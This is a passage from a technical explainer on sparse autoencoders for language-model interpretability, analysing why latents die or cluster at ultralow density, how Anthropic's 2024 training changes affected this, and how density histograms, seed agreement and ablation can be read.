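In the 2023 design, ℓ was fixed at 1, so training could reduce a useless latent's contribution only by reducing f, until the latent was dead. In the April design, ℓ can also shrink. If ℓ approaches zero while f is still positive, the gradient on the encoder fades and the latent keeps firing, although it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction. Its decoder vector still receives a gradient proportional to f, so the vector can still turn towards the error and grow again.

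Adam would weaken this protection, because it enlarges small gradients that always have the same sign. But if the effect is real, it also makes the density histogram harder to interpret. A latent with a tiny decoder vector can fire on one token in a thousand and still be as useless as one in the ultralow-density cluster. It would count towards the upper peak, since density doesn't measure how much a latent contributes. Google DeepMind's group of latents with short decoder vectors may have been like this.

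### Starting weights

The April recipe initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions start out identical. This addresses the earliest step in the dying process, in which a new latent's decoder direction is unrelated to the tokens on which it fires. A latent with matching directions fires only when the activation has a positive component along its decoder direction. As long as the initial reconstruction is small, the error is nearly the whole activation, so the latent's output also has a positive component along the error from the start.

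The size of the initial reconstruction depends on the SAE's width. With random directions, decoder vectors of length c and biases of zero, about half of the m latents fire on each token, and together they produce

```
r ≈ (c² m / 2n) x
```

For n = 512 and c = 0.1, an SAE with 4,096 latents starts by reconstructing about 4% of the activation. One with 131,072 starts at 128%, and one with 4 million at about 41 times the activation. When r is longer than x, the error points the opposite way, and gradient descent pushes every firing latent down. With a smaller c, this happens only at larger m. Anthropic chose c between 0.05 and 1 by what it called an unprincipled method, and reported that the initial loss rose with m and might become a problem for very wide SAEs.

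Gao and colleagues provide the experimental evidence for this change. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their TopK SAEs died. The two countermeasures that worked were initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding the auxiliary loss AuxK. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. Unlike Anthropic's SAEs, TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so these results don't measure how much the same initialization helped Anthropic.

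Anthropic made the same choice in other designs. In a June 2024 note on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, it compared TopK SAEs with Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Both started with matching encoder and decoder weights, but only the Gated SAEs had decoder vectors of unrestricted length.

### A penalty that starts at zero

Anthropic's February explanation was that the L1 penalty killed latents before they learned a useful direction. The April recipe gives latents more time by raising λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. In a run of 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096, that is 10,000 steps, or 41 million tokens.

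With Anthropic's scaling, the component of an activation along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1 for any n, if the activations are spread evenly over all directions. At λ = 5, a latent lowers the loss only where the error's component along its decoder direction exceeds 2.5. For a random direction, this happens on about 0.6% of tokens when the error is the whole activation. At step 1,000, λ is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25 and the share is 40%. These percentages are rough because real activations are not spread evenly. Still, most latents can lower the loss early in the run, and by firing they receive the gradients that improve their decoder directions.

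Other researchers protected latents during the same early period by raising the learning rate gradually. The post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* reports adding a short warm-up because Adam was killing latents, and *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports fewer dead latents with one. The GPT-2 SAEs also used ghost gradients, but only after a latent had not activated for 5,000 steps. Both results support the idea that many latents die early, before any method for reviving them takes effect, though neither isolates the effect of a rising penalty.

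### Changes that probably mattered less

Dropping the pre-encoder bias removes the constant input that, according to Anthropic's February account, gave useless latents their shared encoder direction. This should make the latents less similar, but they could still end up rarely activating, since training can still lower their ordinary encoder biases. Gao and colleagues kept the pre-encoder bias and still found no second peak, so removing it is not necessary to eliminate the peak.

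The April encoder has no pre-encoder bias, which may also be a drawback. Simon and colleagues found latents that were silenced by a large average activation, and these could recover only through that bias. This is probably a minor problem for language models, because their average activations are usually small compared with the variation between tokens.

The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training. In the simple model of dying latents, where 1/p grows in proportion to the total push a latent has received, this decay removes half of the push during that period, or 10% of the total. A dying latent would end with a density about 11% higher, which is too small a change to see on a logarithmic axis. The decay is therefore unlikely to have removed the peak by slowing the decline in density.

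Anthropic's code clips the whole gradient to a maximum length of 1, so if an unusual batch produces a gradient of length 50, the code divides it by 50. This could keep one batch from silencing many latents at once. Anthropic thought clipping might become unnecessary with better starting weights, which suggests that it was compensating for the high initial loss of wide SAEs.

### What a dead count below 1% rules out

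Anthropic writes that wide SAEs trained with its 2023 setup often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. The nearly identical latents may have been the ultralow-density cluster, since Nanda had found that the cluster's encoder directions were almost the same. However, Anthropic does not say which directions matched or how often these latents fired. With the April recipe, the loss kept falling as the SAEs grew to several million latents, and fewer than 1% of the latents were dead at the end of training.

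Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on 10 million samples. This limits how many latents a peak at low density could contain, depending on where the peak lies. If a share s of the latents have density p, about s·e^(−pN) of all latents will not fire on N independent tokens. Keeping this share below 1% gives the largest cluster that could have gone unnoticed.

| Density of the cluster | Chance that a latent counts as dead | Largest cluster consistent with 1% dead |
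|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 90% | 1.1% of latents |
| 10⁻⁷ | 37% | 2.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 14% | 7.4% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 20% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7% | no limit |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005% | no limit |

A cluster at a density of 10⁻⁷, where A/16 had its lower peak, could contain at most 2.7% of the latents. This is a large improvement on the wide SAEs of 2023, where most latents belonged to the cluster. Latents that fire in bursts would lower this limit, because they are more likely to be silent in any given sample. But if the cluster's latents fired only five times as often, it could contain every latent without raising the share of dead latents above 1%.

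The shorter training runs make this gap important. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, while 200,000 steps of 4,096 tokens come to about 0.8 billion. In the simple model with δ = 1/800, a dying latent would fall only to a density of about 10⁻⁶ in the shorter run, so it would almost certainly fire within 10 million samples and count as alive. This value of δ comes from a different training setup, so the calculation doesn't predict the April recipe's results. Still, a fall in the dead count could partly reflect latents having less time to die.

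Anthropic's other published figures are also inconclusive. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, an average of 38.7 latents fired per token, and the reconstruction preserved 96% of the transformer's performance. The average density was therefore 38.7/131,072, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If 60% of the latents had a density of 10⁻⁷, the others would need an average density of only 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, which would be unremarkable. The 96% figure is also compatible with a large ultralow-density cluster, since Nanda's SAE preserved 92% of performance with about 60% of its latents in such a cluster.

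### Density histograms from 2024

The most direct evidence is a histogram by Gao and colleagues, who looked for the second peak that Bricken and colleagues had described and did not find it. The logarithm of density in their SAEs roughly followed a single bell curve. They counted firings over 15 million tokens, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fire 1.5 times on average and have a 22% chance of not firing at all. The histogram would therefore have missed about a fifth of a large cluster at that density, but the rest would have formed a visible pile at the left edge, with one, two or three firings each.

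This evidence comes from a different kind of SAE, however. Gao and colleagues note that AuxK, with its window of 10 million tokens, makes 10⁻⁷ "in some sense the minimum density", so their training repaired latents at about the density where A/16 had its lower peak. TopK also removes the L1 penalty, and with it the steady pressure thought to have given useless latents a common encoder direction. A TopK latent that never ranks among the k largest receives no gradient from the ordinary loss, so its encoder direction stays where it was. The histogram shows that an SAE can lack the low peak, but not that the April recipe would have removed it.

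Later histograms are less likely to reveal the cluster. *Llama Scope* (2024) includes firing frequencies for TopK SAEs trained on three layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with eight latents per dimension of the activation vector. Each SAE allows exactly 50 latents to fire per token, so wider SAEs have lower average densities and their histograms shift to the left. The researchers aimed for about 10% of latents to stay silent over 100,000 tokens, and they expected this group to include both very rare features and training failures. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ has a 99% chance of staying silent over that many tokens. A cluster like the low peak of 2023 could therefore lie entirely within the silent group, but it could not contain much more than 10% of the latents.

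*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK SAEs to embeddings, each a single vector summarising the abstract of an astronomy or computer science paper. Dead latents appeared only in the SAEs with k = 16, and all of them had recovered by the end of training. The paper also includes a histogram of log density, but each abstract counts as one example, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fire on average once in ten million abstracts. The histogram can show that few latents were wasted on these abstracts, but the dataset is too small to measure densities as low as the cluster's.

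### Silent latents in very wide SAEs

The April recipe's low death rate did not hold for larger SAEs. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues used the recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than those in the April experiments. About 2% of latents were dead in their 1-million-latent SAE, 35% in the 4-million-latent SAE and 65% in the 34-million-latent SAE.

| SAE | Latents | Tokens in the dead test | Dead latents |
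|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | up to several million | 10 million | under 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 10 million | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 10 million | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 10 million | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 10 million | 7% |

A cluster at the old position would not explain the last figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65%. Even if every latent in the SAE had a density of 10⁻⁷, only 37% would be silent on 10 million tokens. For 65% to be silent, a typical latent would need a density below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the wasted capacity in these SAEs was therefore in latents that never or almost never fired, rather than in latents that fired once every ten million tokens. Some of these latents may have represented real but extremely rare features, because a sample of this size cannot distinguish such latents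 from ones that never fire.

The contrast with the 16-million-latent SAE suggests that AuxK still helps in very wide SAEs, even though Anthropic saw no gain from ghost gradients or resampling in its April experiments. But the two groups used different models, activations and sparsity methods. The initial overshoot may also explain the difference between Anthropic's narrower and wider SAEs. Unless c shrinks as m grows, an SAE with 34 million latents starts with a reconstruction 34 times as large as one with 1 million, and the first training steps push most of its latents strongly downward.

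In January 2025, Anthropic recommended in notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the initial weights be chosen so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation vector, whatever the SAE's width. It described this as important for avoiding dead latents. In an SAE with 34 million latents, 10,000 is 0.03% of the total, whereas half would fire with random directions and zero biases. Anthropic also increased the sparsity penalty gradually over the entire run, instead of over only the first 5% as in the April recipe.

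By then, dead latents were no longer a serious problem for SAEs of ordinary width on language models. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote in a forum comment in spring 2024 that his team's SAEs on the language model Gemma 7B had few dead latents except at layer 27. Simon and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs without any dead latents on one middle layer of every language model they tried. These results only cover latents that never fire, so a few useless latents might still fire very rarely.

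Simon and colleagues found that latents still die outside language models, and that how many die depends on the activations. With identical settings, over 80% of latents died in early layers of the protein model ESM3 but under 20% in later ones. Even with AuxK, at least 75% of latents died in the worst models.

The densities in these cases also split into two groups, but at different values from those of 2023. Latents that point towards a large average activation fire on nearly every token, and those that point away from it never fire. Before any training, a ReLU SAE would therefore have one peak near a density of 1, and the latents that never fire would not appear on the logarithmic axis.

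## What a density histogram says about the model and what it says about the training

A ReLU SAE that has learned nothing can still have a peak in its density histogram. The histogram's shape depends on the activations of the model under study, the text that produces them, the training of the SAE, and how researchers count firings. Only the activations belong to the model, so a peak is evidence about the model only if the other three could not have produced it.

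### The text, the training and the model

The Arabic-script latent in A/1 shows how the choice of text affects a latent's density. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. If the latent fires on half of all Arabic tokens, its density is 0.5 × 0.0013 / 0.81, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴. On text without any Arabic, only 19% of its firings would remain, and its density would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The latent would move from −3.1 to −3.8 on the logarithmic axis, although neither the transformer nor the SAE had changed.

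Training settings determine the average density, which is L0 divided by the number of latents. In the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, 64 of 16,384 latents fire on each token, so the average density is 0.39% for any model and any text. The activations affect only how the firings are divided among the latents.

Even a wide, smooth histogram need not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE had similar scores for reconstruction and automated explanations. Latents from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. If a latent fires on exactly one token, its density is that token's frequency, so differences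 in token frequency could spread latent densities over several orders of magnitude without any learned computation.

### How counting changes the picture

The number of times a rare latent fires in N independent tokens roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a latent with a true density of 10⁻⁷, this gives:

| Tokens counted | Firings | Usual place on the log axis | Chance of no firing |
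|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 ± 10 | −7.05 to −6.96 | almost 0 |
| 100 million | 10 ± 3 | −7.17 to −6.88 | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 1 ± 1 | −7.0, −6.7 or missing | 37% |

In a sample of 10 million tokens, latents that all have a density of 10⁻⁷ split into separate groups. About 37% never fire, another 37% fire once and appear at −7.0, and 18% fire twice and appear at −6.7. Much rarer latents can also appear at −7.0. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁸ has about a 10% chance of firing, and if it does, it almost always fires only once. A peak at 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, can therefore come from the sample size alone. Researchers can check this by counting again with ten times as many tokens, because a peak caused by sample size will move to the left.

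Latents that never fired have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so their place on the log axis is arbitrary. Nanda's histogram in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* places them at −6.5. They would land there if his code added 10^−6.5 (about 3 × 10⁻⁷) to every density before taking the logarithm. He does not state the constant, but adding one is a common way to handle zeros.

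Such a constant also shifts the rarest latents that fire. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would appear at −6.38, very close to the spike for dead latents, while one with a density of 10⁻⁵ would barely move. A cluster like the one in A/16 would therefore look like dead latents. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, the dead latents would appear at −10 and the cluster at −7.

The cut-off matters even more. With Nanda's cut-off of 10⁻⁴, 60% of the latents in his SAE fell in the cluster, but the cut-off of 10⁻⁶ that Bricken and colleagues used for A/1 would have excluded most of them.

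In other SAEs, a high cut-off would include many latents outside the ultralow-density cluster. Suppose that 10% of latents have densities close to 10⁻⁷ and the rest form a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, centred on 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. A cut-off of 10⁻⁶ would label 12% of the latents ultralow-density, and a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ would label 98%. A reported share of ultralow-density latents therefore means little without the cut-off and the histogram.

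### What the histogram is good for

Bricken and colleagues still found density one of their most useful guides. They had hoped to judge SAEs by a single number, the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data. But some runs with hundreds of latents active per token scored better than much sparser runs, and the scores did not generally correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up combining density with manual inspection, reconstruction loss and toy models whose features they knew in advance.

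A histogram quickly shows some failures of training. When Nanda's L1 penalty was too strong, for example, almost all of his latents were dead. A histogram is less useful for choosing between two runs that both work. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they did not understand the distribution of densities well enough to treat it as a clear signal of progress.

There are also good reasons to expect a language model to have rare features. In one of their wider SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a series of latents that seemed to memorise part of a standard software-licence phrase about merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. Each wider SAE also had rarer latents than the last, and they took this as a sign that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer transformer.

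### From a separate peak to a separate kind of feature

A gap in the histogram does not show that the model has two kinds of feature. In Nanda's run, the lower peak moved to higher densities late in the autoencoder's training, although the weights of gelu-1l and the mixture of text stayed the same. The peak's position therefore cannot depend on the transformer alone.

A single peak in the histogram also doesn't prove that there is only one kind of latent, because a latent for a rare word and a latent that never learned anything useful can fire equally often. Bricken and colleagues therefore needed the encoder biases and the encoder-decoder dot products to separate overlapping clusters.

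A cluster created by training may still contain information about the model, because the autoencoder is trained on the model's activations and the by-products of that training can depend on them.

### What agreement between seeds can show

The cluster's shared encoder direction matched across Nanda's two SAEs, but both used the same transformer, kind of text and loss. Anything these determine will reappear with every seed. For example, two large samples of text give almost the same average activation vector, but this does not make the vector a feature that the transformer uses.

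If Anthropic's February 2024 account is right, the shared direction would also reflect a fact about the activations, namely which of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active, even though none of the latents that share it represents anything.

Agreement across seeds also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the basic design of 2023, 0.3% of latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs of about the same sparsity. But the ReLU SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that an SAE is better, and it is less surprising in an SAE like Nanda's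 than in a TopK SAE.

The result also depends on which weights researchers compare. Nanda compared average encoder directions. If the cluster's decoder directions are random, as Anthropic described them, each one's closest match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Nanda's cluster would then be unstable by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used.

Disagreement between seeds does not prove that a latent is an artefact either. Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 with nearly every seed, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though those features were just as real. The SAEs could find the plane, but many different sets of directions described it about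 equally well.

Seed agreement is still worth measuring because it can detect a difference between trained and untrained models that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automated explanations could still receive high scores. But researchers also need to change the loss or the activations to tell a feature from a systematic artefact.

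### Two removal tests

Nanda changed the SAE to forbid the shared direction, and a new rare cluster formed around a different direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a similar test of whether latents at the other end of the histogram, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, come from SAE training or from the model's activations.

They began with TopK SAEs trained on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had 16,384 or 32,768 latents, and training used 1 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then took the subspace spanned by the dense latents and removed it from the activations:

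```
x′ = x − Q Qᵀ x
```

Here the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They trained a new SAE on the altered activations x′. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They measured all densities on 100 million tokens from a different collection of web text.

With the dense subspace removed, the new SAEs learned "virtually no" dense latents, while the control SAEs still had many. This was true for both widths. In all the SAEs, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps and then stayed stable, unlike the ultralow-density cluster of 2023, which shrank with longer training.

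The dense latents mostly came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covered one line in the activation space. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the subspace they span is much the same with every seed, although the individual latents differ. This resembles the plane in the synthetic experiment.

Some dense latents also have an identifiable role. In a separate set of SAEs on the same model, some tracked a token's distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. One pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing it from the activations made the predictions less uncertain. However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspected that some were noisy mixtures of sparser features.

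Evidence is mixed for a simpler explanation, that dense latents reconstruct the directions in which the activations vary most. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, reports that they align with such directions. The later study found that one pair covered most of the direction with the greatest variance, but that most other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five such directions.

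The two removal tests are more alike than they first appear. For an encoder vector w and a single direction u of length 1,

```
w·(x − (x·u) u) = (w − (w·u) u)·x
```

Removing u from the activations therefore changes the pre-activation in exactly the same way as removing it from the encoder weights, which is what Nanda did. But Nanda's SAE still had to reconstruct the full activations, while the new Gemma SAEs no longer had to reconstruct the dense subspace.

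The tests also removed different amounts. Nanda removed one direction from a 2,048-dimensional space. The Gemma study removed the whole span of the dense latents, which numbered about 100 in a comparable SAE with 16,384 latents. That procedure would not work for Nanda's cluster, because its 9,800 decoder directions were scattered, and that many random vectors span all 2,048 dimensions. Removing their span would leave no activations to train on.

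Together, the results suggest that the dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation space, while the rare cluster does not depend on the direction its latents share. This is what one would expect if the rare latents form because they have nothing useful to reconstruct. Nanda's evidence is weaker because he reported only one new SAE and no control.

To test Anthropic's account with a closer counterpart to the Gemma test, researchers could set the most weakly active neurons of gelu-1l to zero, leave them out of the SAE's pre-encoder bias, and train a new SAE. As a control, they could do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If the account is right, useless latents should still come to activate rarely but no longer share the old direction.

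### Changing only the penalty

The Gemma result does not mean that the number of dense latents depends only on the model. Anthropic's tanh experiment from February 2024 shows how much the penalty matters. For an activation f, the penalty and its slope are

```
penalty = (A/B) tanh(B f)
slope   = A / cosh²(B f)
```

where A sets the strength and B sets how soon the penalty levels off. The slope is A when f is close to zero, 0.42 A at f = 1/B and only 0.01 A at f = 3/B. Anthropic hoped to avoid the way an L1 penalty shrinks strong activations.

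The new SAEs did better on the usual measures, preserving more of the transformer's performance for a given number of active latents, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to the additional high-density latents, the densest of which fired on over 10% of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, and neither did several small changes to the SAE's design.

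The penalty alone can therefore move the upper end of a density histogram. This is compatible with the Gemma study, since a model may have signals that are present on most tokens while the penalty influences whether the SAE represents them with a few dense latents or many sparse ones. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* discusses changing the training to avoid dense latents, but one participant in the discussion left open whether the solution would be better training or a better way to interpret dense latents.

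The tanh result is another reason to look at histograms, since the density plots helped explain a problem that did not show up in the performance scores. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out a related flaw in interpretability scores that average over uniformly sampled latents. If 50 latents out of 16,384 each fire on 20% of tokens, they make up only 0.3% of the sample but account for 10 of the latents active on an average token. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting the scores by density.

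This weighting has the opposite drawback for the ultralow-density cluster. Nanda's 9,800 rare latents together account for less than one active latent per token, so a weighted score would barely reflect that they take up 60% of the SAE. The weighted score measures how interpretable the SAE is in use, while the unweighted score measures how much of its capacity went to interpretable latents.

### Checks for a rare latent

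Researchers can start checking whether a rare latent is meaningful by looking at the texts on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues measured what share of the Arabic latent's firings were on Arabic script and how well the latent tracked the presence of Arabic. The share was 25% for its weakest activations but 98% for its strong ones, so judging the latent only by its weak firings would have been misleading.

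A very rare latent provides few firings to examine, but even three can be strong evidence if the hypothesis comes first. If someone predicts that a latent detects Arabic and its next three firings, in separate texts, are all on Arabic, the probability of that by chance is 0.0013³, or about one in 450 million. An explanation invented after seeing the three examples is much weaker evidence. If all the firings come from one document, an accidental pattern can also look like a topic. Readers can also miss a real pattern, as happened at first with the base64 latent.

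The cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is quicker to compute. A value near zero suggests that the latent does not reconstruct what it detects. But healthy latents need not have a value near 1. The median among Nanda's latents outside the cluster was 0.5, perhaps because the best direction for detecting a feature also has to avoid interference from other features.

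This check is less informative for SAEs that start with identical encoder and decoder directions, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. A latent that dies early in such a run may still have matching directions and pass the check without having learned anything. The same is true of a latent that resampling has just reset.

Searching for near-copies among the encoder directions would have found Nanda's cluster immediately, but it can miss other failed latents because they do not always converge. Silent latents in a TopK SAE, for instance, can keep their random starting directions. The search can also flag meaningful latents. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text whose encoder directions were alike, although less so than their decoder directions. Similar encoder directions are therefore suspicious mainly when the decoder directions are unrelated.

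Ablation tests whether a latent matters to the model. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP activation,

```
x → x − f_i d_i
```

and measured how the transformer's predictions changed. For a rare latent, the measurement has to cover only the tokens on which it fires. If its removal raises the prediction loss by 1 on each of those tokens, a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ changes the average loss by only 10⁻⁷, which no ordinary evaluation would detect.

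A large effect from removing one latent can mislead, because subtracting any sufficiently long vector can disturb the predictions. A control should subtract a random vector of the same length. A small effect can also mislead if other latents carry the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues instead removed groups of latents, with four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable latents' lower density. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage. But a latent that matters only in a few rare contexts could easily be missed in such an average.

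The most demanding check is to train again under different conditions and look for the same latent. Changing only the seed would reject too many latents. Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% were shared between two seeds. A rare feature may also be missing from the second SAE because learning more common features reduced the loss more. Longer training does not remove the problem, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of latents unstable after 10 billion tokens.

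Changing the suspected cause is more informative. If a latent's direction depends on the pre-encoder bias, training without that bias should change the direction, while a latent for Hebrew script should still respond to Hebrew. But an artefact with a different cause would remain, so the result can only rule out explanations that someone has thought to test.
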